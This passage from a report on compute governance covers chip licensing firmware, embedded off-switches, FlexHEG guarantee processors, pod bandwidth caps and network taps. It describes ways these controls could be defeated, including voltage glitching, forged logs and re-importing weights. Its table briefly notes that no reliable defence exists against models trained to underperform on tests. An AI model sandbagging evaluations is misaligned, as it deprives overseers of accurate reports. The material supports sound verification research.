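Petrie's firmware would count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, rather than FLOP. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over six days at 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they approximate time in use. Chips also tend to have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

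An allowance counted in clock cycles runs down even while the chip waits for data, so 4.5 × 10^15 cycles last 29 days however much computation the chip does. An allowance counted in FLOP would last under 12 days at the H100's full 16-bit rate, and would never run out on a chip that did no arithmetic. Counting cycles still limits computation, because an H100 working at its peak for 29 days would perform 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is accurate enough for switching chips on and off, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a training run had passed a legal threshold, since the true figure could be anywhere between zero and that maximum.

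### Counters the chip already has

As Ansari recounts, Kulp and colleagues noted that a manufacturer could adapt the H100's existing FLOP counters by adding logic to compare the count with the licence's maximum. This would be the cheapest way to build a meter, because most of the hardware already exists.

Engineers designed these counters to help programmers find out why their code is slow, and had no reason to protect them from the chip's owner. Software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the least secure of the three designs for on-chip metering, and would use them for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. A more secure option is to put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure and have it supervise the chip.

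Petrie's cycle counter has similar problems. An attacker might interfere with the wires that carry the clock signal, or find a way to use the chip that avoids the comparison with the allowance. He proposes that the firmware take several readings and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. The H100's other counters could supply more readings. A chip that reported hardly any arithmetic while drawing full power and moving large amounts of data would at least look suspicious.

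### Ten thousand switches on one chip

With firmware licensing, an attacker needs to defeat only one check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of independent checks into the chip. Each is a small circuit, called a security block, that performs a minor operation the chip needs. One block might add numbers, while another might send data left or right depending on the first digit of its address.

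Each block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, the owner sends it to the regulator, and the regulator returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance, then reduces it by one each time it performs its operation. At zero the block stops, and the chip's computations fail. The public key is part of the circuit's wiring, so the block holds no secret for an attacker to steal. Petrie estimates that the chance of a new random number matching one the regulator has already licensed is about 10^-25.

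The circuit that checks signatures makes up nearly all of the block. It takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random-number generator adds only about 70. The total is under 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use under 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or less than 0.5%.

To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Engineers can edit a finished chip with a focused ion beam, but the most common machines are too coarse for the features on the latest AI chips. Attackers can also disturb the chip's voltage at the right moment to make a circuit skip a check. This is unreliable even against one circuit, and the attacker would have to make it work against thousands.

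Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block once designers add defences against voltage attacks and against side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from a chip's power use. Side channels matter less for Petrie's main design, because its blocks contain no secrets. If the defences made each block ten times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the chip's transistors, and a manufacturer would object to that. A thousand blocks of that size would take up 0.5%.

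Many copies of a circuit do not protect against a design mistake, because every copy has the same flaw. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip. Some would use signature methods that resist quantum computers, and some would share a secret key with the regulator. Others would use no cryptography and would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to supply a different selection of about 50 of them. A saboteur at the chip designer or the factory could still add a way to bypass every block, so Petrie wants auditors to examine the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

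However, the blocks are poorly suited to measuring a chip's total computation, because each one counts only its own additions or data packets and nothing in the design combines the counts. To enforce an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, the regulator would have to estimate how often a typical workload uses each block, and an unusual workload would use up some blocks' allowances early. Petrie suggests that later versions might also keep a tamper-resistant record of the computations they allow.

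### The CNAS plan and its timetable

The CNAS paper *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes a single hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. It would also check for a licence where the rules required one. The scheme would apply mainly to data-centre chips, with at most limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs if these also come under export controls.

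CNAS proposes introducing the scheme in stages. Manufacturers would first put licensing firmware on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. They would then make the hardware tamper-evident, which could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later chips would be increasingly tamper-proof, making inspections less important. To encourage companies to do this, the US Commerce Department would promise them access to export markets for chips with the required features.

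The think tank estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari cites the same report's estimate that the chips would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies had started in January 2024, they would have finished both steps between mid-2029 and early 2032.

Petrie estimated that the firmware version would take much less time, with a proof of concept in three months, a more robust version in six, and deployment within a year. He thought it would probably be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limit that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because licensing firmware does not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. He acknowledged that the difficulty depends on chip details that manufacturers do not publish.

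In April 2026, Ansari rated both on-chip metering and embedded off-switches "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness, which means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. More recently, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) wrote in *Resourced Authority* that offline licensing and related mechanisms "now prototype" a way of enforcing limits on compute, but for offline licensing they cite the CNAS report and a design by Petrie.

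According to Fist (2024), researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the start-up Mithril Security gave an earlier demonstration on a CPU in November 2023. They used the security module of an Intel chip to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. This showed that existing hardware can control access to a model, but it did not test whether a GPU can reliably count its own computation.

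### What a licence can enforce

A licence lets the regulator control which chips may compute and how much, but gives it less control over when. Petrie's firmware licence has no expiry date, so an owner could save up licences and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, the regulator could demand attestation that the owner had used its earlier licences. Even without stockpiling, the chips would not all stop at once. If each had a 29-day licence and they had started on different days, half would still be running two weeks after the regulator stopped issuing licences.

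A licence also identifies a chip, not its user. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Under offline licensing, the shell company would have had to keep applying for licences, which would have given investigators more time to expose it. But it could have emailed the licences to China. So the regulator would also need to check where the chips were, through further inspections or by technical means.

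A licence also doesn't control which model the owner trains, because its allowance counts operations the same way for every workload. The regulator may ask about the purpose on the application form, but the chip doesn't check the answer. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department asked for hardware that could limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities. Offline licensing can do this only by also limiting every other workload on the same chips.

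Adding up the licences a company has received gives an upper limit on the training it could have done with its licensed chips. A company with fewer than 10,000 licences of 10^21 FLOP cannot have used those chips to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, which could clear a small company of suspicion. But a company with 10,000 busy chips would need that many licences every month even if it trained nothing. Petrie mentions that future licences might apply only to approved workloads or to particular model weights, but leaves the design of such licences to later work.

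### When licensing fails

Approved owners will worry that the mechanism might stop their chips by mistake. The chips in a large run synchronise their work, so losing one can interrupt all of them. If a fault in the licensing circuits stopped each chip once in ten years, about eight chips would stop each day in a cluster of 30,000. Petrie replies that manufacturers already include many third-party circuits in their chips and know how to test them. That is reasonable, but most of those circuits were not designed to shut down the chip whenever a check fails.

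A network failure could also stop licences from arriving. Petrie would make each licence last for days, to allow time for repairs, and plan for emergency delivery by satellite or on a physical storage device. Longer licences would make it harder for the regulator to stop the chips quickly. It would be even worse if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, because the chips would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie would therefore keep encrypted backups of the key in several places.

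The random numbers from the security blocks also have to leave the data centre, which is a problem for sites that are cut off from the internet for security. Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so a spy could in principle hide stolen files among them, and Petrie acknowledges that owners may worry about such leaks. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of output, close to what 1,000 blocks on one chip would produce. With 10,000 blocks, it would be 160 kilobytes per chip, or nearly 5 gigabytes for a cluster of 30,000 chips.

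### Control of the signing key

Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for instance two-thirds of an approved group. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. In the firmware version, the manufacturer's key is just as important, because whoever holds it can sign new firmware that ignores licences. Wiring the regulator's public key into the chip removes that power, but then nobody can replace the key on existing chips after a theft.

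The legitimate holder of the key can also abuse it. A country that depends on imported chips would be giving a foreign authority the power to shut down its data centres. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a member's reactors. Nvidia, whose cooperation any scheme would need, publicly opposes kill switches in its chips.

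Requiring several signatures protects against key theft much better than against a shutdown. The chips stop without a licence, so regulators can stop them by refusing to sign. If six of nine countries must approve each licence, any four can turn off everyone's chips. If only three must approve, a shutdown takes seven countries, but a thief needs only three keys. Ansari found proposals to share control among several countries but no detailed design, and rates the idea as speculative.

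Chandra and colleagues propose letting the people affected decide whether an AI agent receives a compute licence. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and the formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one, so five supporters who give 4 units each would outweigh an opponent who gives 36. The proposal excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it would not settle who should license the most dangerous training runs.

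Many people also distrust government mechanisms in chips because of the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials read private data. CNAS argues that a well-designed mechanism needs no back door or secret monitoring. This answers the concern about surveillance well, since Petrie's regulator needs only an identity number or a random number from each chip. The argument does not address the concern about shutdowns.

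### Chips already sold

Owners who never install the licensing firmware can keep using their chips without a licence. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to update their chips or, if the law does not allow this, make the update a condition of buying more. Manufacturers could also withdraw the warranty from chips that lack the update. These measures might persuade a large cloud company that buys new chips every year, but they would have little effect on someone who already has smuggled chips and no warranty.

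Rohlf argues that the mechanism offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because an adversary will use the ones without it. That seems too strong, since an adversary who needs thousands of chips may not find enough of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes firmware that disables a chip when its licence expires, aims only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. It would keep export controls in place and does not claim perfect security.

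Shavit expected older chips to matter less over time. Emberson and Owen, whom Petrie cites, estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip required a licence, the older chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total after 40 months. But apart from those that had worn out, the older chips would all still exist, and their owners could use them for training runs as large as before.

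## A secure processor that checks rules before a chip runs

A chip under offline licensing counts only its own work, so its count cannot show whether the chip is part of one large training run or one of fifty small ones. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would let chips pass their counts to one another along with the data. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, and *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full design. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanism's purpose, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines how to build it.

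Each GPU would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small auxiliary computer called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data and instructions going to or from the GPU would pass through this processor, an arrangement the designers call an interlock. The processor could read, encrypt, sign or block the traffic. Its rules would be software, so authorised parties could change them without replacing the chip.

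The scheme is meant mainly for states that have no third party they would all trust to inspect their AI programmes. A processor that every side had audited could check a rule inside the machine and report only that the operator had complied. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) argues that penalties after the fact are not enough, because unless governments are confident that nobody will break a rule, they will keep worrying about who can release more powerful capabilities sooner.

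### Following a FLOP limit from chip to chip

To enforce a rule that no model may use more than 10^26 FLOP, for example, the operator in Petrie and Aarne's design first switches each chip off for long enough to clear its memory. When the chip restarts, its guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero. It then updates the count using the GPU's performance counters, the kernels sent to the GPU, or a rougher estimate based on power use.

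During training, the GPU repeatedly sends gradients, intermediate results and weights to other GPUs. The guarantee processor attaches a log to the front of each transfer and authenticates both the log and the data, so the receiving processor can verify that they came from a genuine guarantee processor and were not altered on the way. The log has one line for each chip whose work could have affected the data, with that chip's session number and FLOP count. The receiving processor merges this log into its own, adding any missing chips and keeping the higher count for any chip that appears in both. The sum of the FLOP counts in the merged log is the compute that could have contributed to the data now on the receiving chip.

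Giving each chip a separate line in the message prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the message carried only the total of 3,000, chip A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With a line for each chip, chip A adds only chip B's 1,000 to its own 2,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

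In the earlier example of 30,000 chips training for 97 days, the chips exchange results at every step, so their logs would soon be nearly identical, with 30,000 lines each. Each line would grow to about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and each log's total would reach 10^26 FLOP. If fifty customers had instead used 600 of the chips each, a plain counter on any chip would still show about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, but no log would have more than 600 lines or a total above 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

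The log also makes it harder to lie about what the chips are doing. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says that 80% of a data centre is running inference when all of it is training one model. Ordinary accounts might not expose this, but the chips' logs would show that their work had gone into the same weights.

To enforce the limit, the processor refuses any operation that would combine results whose total compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP. If the purpose is only verification, it lets the run continue and signs a certificate for the finished weights. The certificate can contain the full log, which lets someone who later merges two models avoid counting shared work twice. It can instead contain only a statement that the model used less than 10^26 FLOP, which reveals much less about how the developer trained it.

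A developer may also want to prove that it has trained nothing above the limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest collecting certificates for all the work in a data centre, including idle time, and showing that they add up to its full capacity. This would cover only chips with guarantee processors, so the verifier would still need a registry or another way to look for chips without them.

### Data from outside the cluster

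A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, exporting the weights, and loading them onto new chips as if they were ordinary training data. The new chips would start counting from zero. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the processor therefore records a hash and the size of any data that arrives without a log. An auditor can later confirm that the hash matches data they have inspected, such as text written by people.

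Alternatively, the processor could accept outside data only if an auditor's confirmation or a public blockchain record shows that its hash is several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting ten times. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to prevent separate clusters from secretly training the same model at the same time, because training requires such frequent communication. Small amounts of data could enter without a delay if the processor recorded them and stopped them from accumulating.

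The total would still differ from the legal one. The count starts when the chip is switched on, so if a chip had run inference for a month, all of that work would be added to a training run's total unless the operator restarted the chip first. The log can also miss work that European rules include, such as generating synthetic examples that the developer discards. If a chip sends none of its examples to another chip, its work never appears in the other chip's log.

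### The cost of reading all the traffic

Each line of the log takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small beside the gigabytes that chips exchange. The log for 30,000 chips would be under a megabyte, but that is small only if each message is much larger. If all 30,000 chips averaged 10 gigabytes of gradients in a single ring, each would send pieces of about a third of a megabyte, and the log would be larger than the piece itself. Real clusters usually use smaller groups and bigger pieces. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of a whole group.

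Encryption needs more work from the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating everything an H100 sends over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between nearby GPUs, would take about 3% of its computing power. Doing the same for the slower connection to the wider network would take only 0.5%, while encrypting all traffic to the GPU's memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do this work instead of the GPU's arithmetic units, and the H100 already has some for the slower connection. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think developers would normally accept an overhead of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it.

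They favour putting the guarantee processor in the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Cards on the market can encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second, and a data centre can replace the card without redesigning the GPU. Amazon already fits its own cards in servers with Nvidia's GPUs.

However, traffic over NVLink does not pass through the network card. Nvidia's NVL72 system uses NVLink to connect 72 GPUs in one rack. A processor on the card could therefore monitor data leaving the rack, but not most of the traffic inside it. One solution would be to seal the whole rack and count it as a single unit, which would also shorten the logs. The processor would then need reliable FLOP counts from all 72 GPUs, which the interlock alone could not supply.

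### Rules beyond FLOP

Petrie and colleagues list many other rules that a guarantee processor might check or enforce. They call their descriptions rough sketches and are not confident that all the rules are practical. The table separates the rules that have a method from those that are still mostly ideas.

| Rule | How the processor would check it | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a model's total FLOP | Combine the logs from all contributing chips | Step-by-step design |
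| Limit on the amount of training data | Track data in the same way as FLOP | Outline based on the FLOP design |
| Training only on approved data | Record hashes for an auditor to compare | Outline, but the audit may expose private data |
| Weights usable only on approved chips | Encrypt them so that only those chips can read them | Outline based on standard cryptography |
| Test that hides the weights and the questions from the other side | Run the test in protected hardware and release only the score | Prototype on existing hardware |
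| Tests at regular intervals during training | Stop the run if a test is missing or the score is too high | Idea, with no reliable defence against models trained to underperform |
| Ban on a training method or model design | Infer the method from a record of the computation | Idea |
| Limits on the behaviour of military AI | Attest to the system's configuration | Speculation |

Encrypted weights may be the most useful of these. A developer could send a model to another country's data centre, and the chips there would run it without letting anyone copy it or remove its safeguards. The processors could enforce a ban on exporting the weights even if the operator fully controlled the host software.

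Enforcing a ban on a training method requires a record of what the GPU computed. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it takes place, including its inputs and where the result goes. The secure processor would then recompute a random sample of the results to check the declarations. It would need about as much computing power as one of the 192 main arithmetic units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

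Petrie and Aarne regard this record as the most valuable research goal, but its size is a serious problem. They assume that a GPU runs ten kernels per second and that describing each one takes one kilobyte, which comes to one gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. Ten kernels per second seems much too low for training, since a single step launches thousands. At 1,000 per second, even 30,000 chips would generate 30 gigabytes per second. No guarantee processor could store the whole record, so the chips would have to check it in pieces, with a different method for each rule. Limits on FLOP are easier to check because a short log is enough.

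### Changing the rules

The processor accepts a new rule only if enough authorised parties have signed it. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. If the operator only wants to prove compliance, it can install updates when it likes, because each certificate identifies the rules in force. If updates were compulsory, the processor would enforce them by stopping the chip when its permission to run expired, perhaps after three months. This would give the signatories much the same power over the chip as a licence would.

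Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting that power with a baseline set of rules that the owner could always fall back on. For example, the baseline might allow any work on a small enough cluster. But if the baseline had a flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

Dalrymple originally went further, envisioning that governments would never need to know who owned a chip or where it was, and that fixed rules would prevent later updates from adding surveillance. In the 2025 study, he and his co-authors concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions because it would require a precise definition of a "backdoor" and permanent firmware with no mistakes. Early devices would also need occasional physical inspections, so inspectors would have to know where the chips were.

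### Building the processor

A dedicated guarantee processor can be much simpler than a GPU, so its makers could publish the design without revealing the GPU's secrets. Inspectors could then compare randomly chosen processors with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest placing three processors from different manufacturers in each device and following the majority when they disagree. This would make it harder for one manufacturer to secretly build in a way around the rules, although a single bad processor might still disrupt the chip.

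The safest place for the processor is on the GPU itself, where its connections are hardest to reach. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add it. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier training, for a total of about four to eight years. A replacement network card could be ready sooner and would work with existing chips, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the GPU.

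A firmware update could be even faster. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which have access to the whole chip. Nvidia could in principle program them to check rules, but its proprietary hardware would be harder for outsiders to audit.

Published work on FlexHEGs describes prototypes and plans for parts of the system, but no complete device ready for a data centre. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that they were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts and open-source designs. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and was not intended to meet all their security requirements. The 2025 study mentions a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which would reveal much less than an interlock would. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were also working on software that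 uses security features in existing chips to sign records of training. Such software can support a developer's claims, but it cannot stop the developer from running something else.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system for leading GPUs. Their estimates for the system's four projects total 50 to 90 person-years. They hoped to have devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. Their timetable of two to four years assumes the device fits easily into existing servers, and it would have ended between 2027 and 2029 if work had started when they published in April 2025.

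### Enclosures for different attackers

No known enclosure is strictly tamper-proof. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects an attempt to open it and erases its secret keys or permanently disables the GPU. The choice between them depends on whether the attacker cares about being caught.

A company that breaks a domestic rule will usually try to do so secretly. Petrie and Aarne expect it to rely on a few trusted employees, because each additional person might report it, although they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Tamper-evident seals, cameras and random inspections may be enough against such a company. A state that secretly breaks a treaty could employ hundreds of specialists and might even have helped design the device. Tamper evidence can still work against it, because it is hard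 to open many enclosures without leaving traces.

A state that openly abandons a treaty has no reason to fear inspectors and could put thousands of experts to work on the chips it already owns. The enclosure would therefore have to disable each GPU before anyone reached the guarantee processor. One way is to build into the chip thousands or millions of tiny switches that can be set once and never reset. Another is to store enough electricity next to the chip to destroy it. Both methods need a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off.

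Attackers with physical access have broken commercial secure hardware, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures. They do not know how much this would cost per device, which matters because an attacker might need to repeat the work on thousands of chips.

A limit on total FLOP may need stronger protection than that argument implies. Every processor relies on the logs the others send, so a single compromised device could in principle send false information about where a set of weights came from. If inspectors checked 300 random chips in a cluster of 30,000, they would have only a 1% chance of picking that device. Petrie and Aarne recognise that one compromised processor could forge messages from others whose keys it holds. They suggest extra signatures to limit this, but these would not stop the device from sending false logs under its own identity.

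The enclosure must also let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from Nvidia's B200, through openings that an attacker cannot use. It also makes repairs harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Sealing each GPU separately would let technicians replace it as they do now. A sealed rack is easier to design, but it would need spare chips inside to keep working after several failed. False alarms are another risk, particularly if the enclosure destroys an expensive GPU each time.

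### Reasons for caution

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, has argued for tempering enthusiasm for hardware-enabled mechanisms. The FlexHEG designers also accept several reasons for caution. A processor can check a computation but not how someone will use the result. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the computation may be the same whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

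Developers could also keep each model below the limit and combine several afterwards. The chips would have no obvious way to detect that the separately trained models were parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues reply that splitting a system into smaller parts should make it less capable, and that regulators could look for many similar runs at once. Their reply is plausible, but it depends on how developers build future models, and regulators would again have to rely partly on what developers report.

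A similar problem arises if developers are allowed to move finished weights to chips without guarantee processors, where they could train them further or merge them with others. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would improve a model more than a tenfold increase in training compute, and suggest lowering the limit to allow for it. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, that could mean controlling the export of weights from models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, which would affect many more models.

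The designers aim to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors, rather than impossible, with inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies providing further protection. They also argue that early versions would be useful even if rival states did not fully trust them. Improved security could protect model weights from theft, and a small number of trusted devices would be enough for two countries to test a model together. But governments can introduce inspections and rewards for whistleblowers much sooner than FlexHEGs. Petrie and colleagues accept that states may not need FlexHEGs if they come to trust one another enough to rely on such measures.

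## Limits and monitors on the links between chips

FlexHEG logs would show which chips had trained a model together. A cruder approach is to restrict the links between chips so that only a limited number of chips can work on the same model. A large training run needs those links at every step, but customers running separate jobs have no reason to send one another data.

The amount of data also grows with the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, nobody could efficiently train a model with more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, because moving the data would take too long. This limit is 200 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, but slower links would lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which would restrict bandwidth (how much data a link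 carries per second) or latency (how long the data takes to arrive).

### The fixed set

The RAND report by Kulp and colleagues proposes a "fixed set" of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work. Chips are grouped into pods, and each chip can exchange data at full speed only with others in its pod, and very slowly with anything outside it. A root of trust, a small protected part of the hardware on which the other security checks rely, confirms that the pod's connections match those approved. If the chips detect altered firmware or an extra chip, they stop working.

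A fixed set of chips limits the size of a run without counting any operations. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a pod of 200 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^25 FLOP and forty years to reach 10^26. But the limit weakens as chips improve. With chips three times as fast, a pod of the same size would reach 10^25 in about 16 months, so regulators would have to approve smaller pods for each new generation of chips.

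The pod limit works only if the links between pods are too slow to join them into one large cluster. The gradients of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them once takes about 2 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, the combined rate of an H100's NVLink connections, and 160 seconds at 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second.

Suppose a developer trains this model on 30,000 H100s, divided into 150 pods of 200, and each step covers 20 million tokens. The chips need about 10 seconds to do the arithmetic for one step. If the chips in each pod share a single 100-gigabit link to the outside, each pod needs at least 160 seconds to send its gradients. The chips are then idle most of the time, and a run that would have taken 97 days takes about four and a half years.

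The cap has to apply to the whole pod. If every chip had its own 100-gigabit link, the 200 chips could each send a different part of the gradients at the same time and finish in 0.8 seconds. The revoked American order used 100 gigabits per second as one of its criteria for reportable clusters, but limiting each chip to that speed would hardly slow this run.

### Inference and other customers

A customer who only runs finished models would notice much less. The weights of the trillion-parameter model fill 25 H100s, so the model and its working memory fit in a pod of 200. Only the users' questions and the model's answers have to pass through the slow link. Even if the pod produced 100,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, the text would use about 3 of the link's 100,000 megabits per second. Loading a new model would take only 160 seconds. A provider that generates video, or that divides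 the work on each request among several pods, would need more bandwidth.

The limit could hurt scientific customers more, because the chips running a large climate simulation also have to exchange results constantly. O'Gara and colleagues list the effect on work other than AI training as an open question, particularly if network equipment enforces the limit.

By contrast, a bandwidth cap may restrict reinforcement learning too little. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, in which a model attempts tasks. Many pods could produce attempts and send them as text to one pod that updates the weights. If that pod sent out new weights every half hour, a 160-second transfer would take only 9% of the time. The cap would still confine the updates to one pod, but much of the run's computation could happen in other pods.

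### Adjustable caps and checks on the cluster

A permanent group is hard to maintain because chips in large clusters fail often, and a replacement would not be on the pod's approved list. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also consider an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip will communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can raise the cap. Chips check the cap periodically, and if the regulator has lowered it, they reduce or cut off their communication. A regulator could approve a large cluster for one developer while keeping everyone else's small, but it could also break up a working cluster, which owners would probably dislike as much as they dislike licences.

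The same identity checks can support verification without imposing any limit. A developer that used 30,000 chips for a training run could understate it by reporting the operations of only 10,000. If each chip could prove which others it had exchanged data with, the unreported chips would appear in the records of the reported ones.

O'Gara and colleagues do not settle which part of the cluster should make these checks. Management software already has the most information. Nvidia's tools for communication between GPUs, network management and cluster management can describe a cluster's layout in detail, but the operator controls them. Data centres also combine equipment from different suppliers, each with its own tools. Firmware in chips and network switches is harder to alter but has much less information, because a switch or network card has data only about the devices directly connected to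 it.

Encryption could enforce a limit without a view of the whole cluster. If every chip encrypted all the data it sent to other chips, only chips with the right keys could use it, and whoever issued the keys could decide how many chips worked together. The H100 would probably need extra circuits to encrypt NVLink traffic. Developers may want these circuits anyway, since they would protect the weights from eavesdroppers on the cables. Without the extra circuits, chips could challenge one another at random times to prove their identity, but this would be less secure.

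An attacker might not need to compromise every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. With 150 pods of 200 chips, one compromised chip per pod might be enough. If tampering left visible traces, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 150. With two pods of 15,000 chips, two compromised chips might be enough, and the same inspection would have only a 2% chance of finding one. Small pods therefore make this kind of tampering easier to detect, as well as limiting each pod's computing power.

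Data could also leave a chip through its PCIe connection to the server's main processor, which could pass it on to other machines. This route would be slower than a direct link, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to slow it further. But the server also uses PCIe for ordinary work, so the delay could affect customers who follow the rules.

### Devices that watch the network

Verifiers can also leave the links at full speed and record what passes over them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes network taps, which are separate devices that intercept and log data moving between parts of a cluster. The verifier could add taps to chips whose built-in security it does not trust. Both the operator and the verifier would examine the taps' design. The operator would keep the taps off the internet so that they could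 not secretly send out the operator's data, and the verifier would want them in tamper-evident enclosures.

Taps between individual chips would collect the most information, but Baker and colleagues think they would be very difficult to install. NVLink is proprietary, manufacturers package memory together with the chip, and both NVLink and the memory connection carry terabytes per second. Taps between servers would be easier to build because the links there carry around 100 gigabytes per second and have more open specifications. Like a guarantee processor on the network card, these taps would miss the traffic over NVLink.

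Even between servers, nobody could store all the traffic. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs with eight per server has 3,750 servers. If each sent 100 gigabytes per second, the taps would collect 32 exabytes per day, enough to fill 32 million one-terabyte drives. Baker and colleagues therefore want the taps to keep random samples or to process the data as it arrives. A sample of one part in a million would be a manageable 32 terabytes per day.

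A verifier can tell which machines on such a network work together, and for how long, from the size and timing of transfers and the machines' addresses, without reading the data. In ordinary training, the same machines exchange similar amounts of data at every step for weeks, while traffic from a chatbot service rises and falls with demand. The amount of data can also help the verifier estimate the model's size. If 150 pods average their gradients in a ring, each pod sends almost twice the size of the gradients. Nearly 4 terabytes per pod at each step would therefore suggest 2 terabytes of gradients, or about one trillion parameters at 16 bits each.

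The network can also show how many machines took part, the figure in the European Commission's hardware formula that a single chip cannot supply. However, the traffic pattern is only circumstantial evidence of training, because simulations also exchange data regularly and an operator could add irrelevant traffic. An honest cloud provider needs no new devices for this kind of monitoring because, according to Ansari, providers already keep records of network use.

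Baker and colleagues want to go further and confirm that a cluster ran only the programs its operator declared. Their taps would therefore also sample the contents of the traffic, including the kernels sent to each GPU. Chips that both sides had secured would rerun some of these kernels to check that the instructions do what the operator claims. The verifier would then have to check that the kernels and data match the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. It could try to predict the traffic from the program or reconstruct the program from the traffic.

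The encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues propose for enforcing a cap would make monitoring even harder, because the taps could record the size and timing of the data but not its readable contents. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator disclose its keys only to analysis chips that it supervises, if the hardware allows this. The verifier would also need to use physical inspections and cameras to look for cables and other connections that bypass the taps.

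Precise results might require a tap for every GPU, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. A tap for each server rack would be cheaper but leave more room for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues think monitoring from outside the chip is best suited to rules under which a small amount of undeclared computation does not matter.

### Training with less communication

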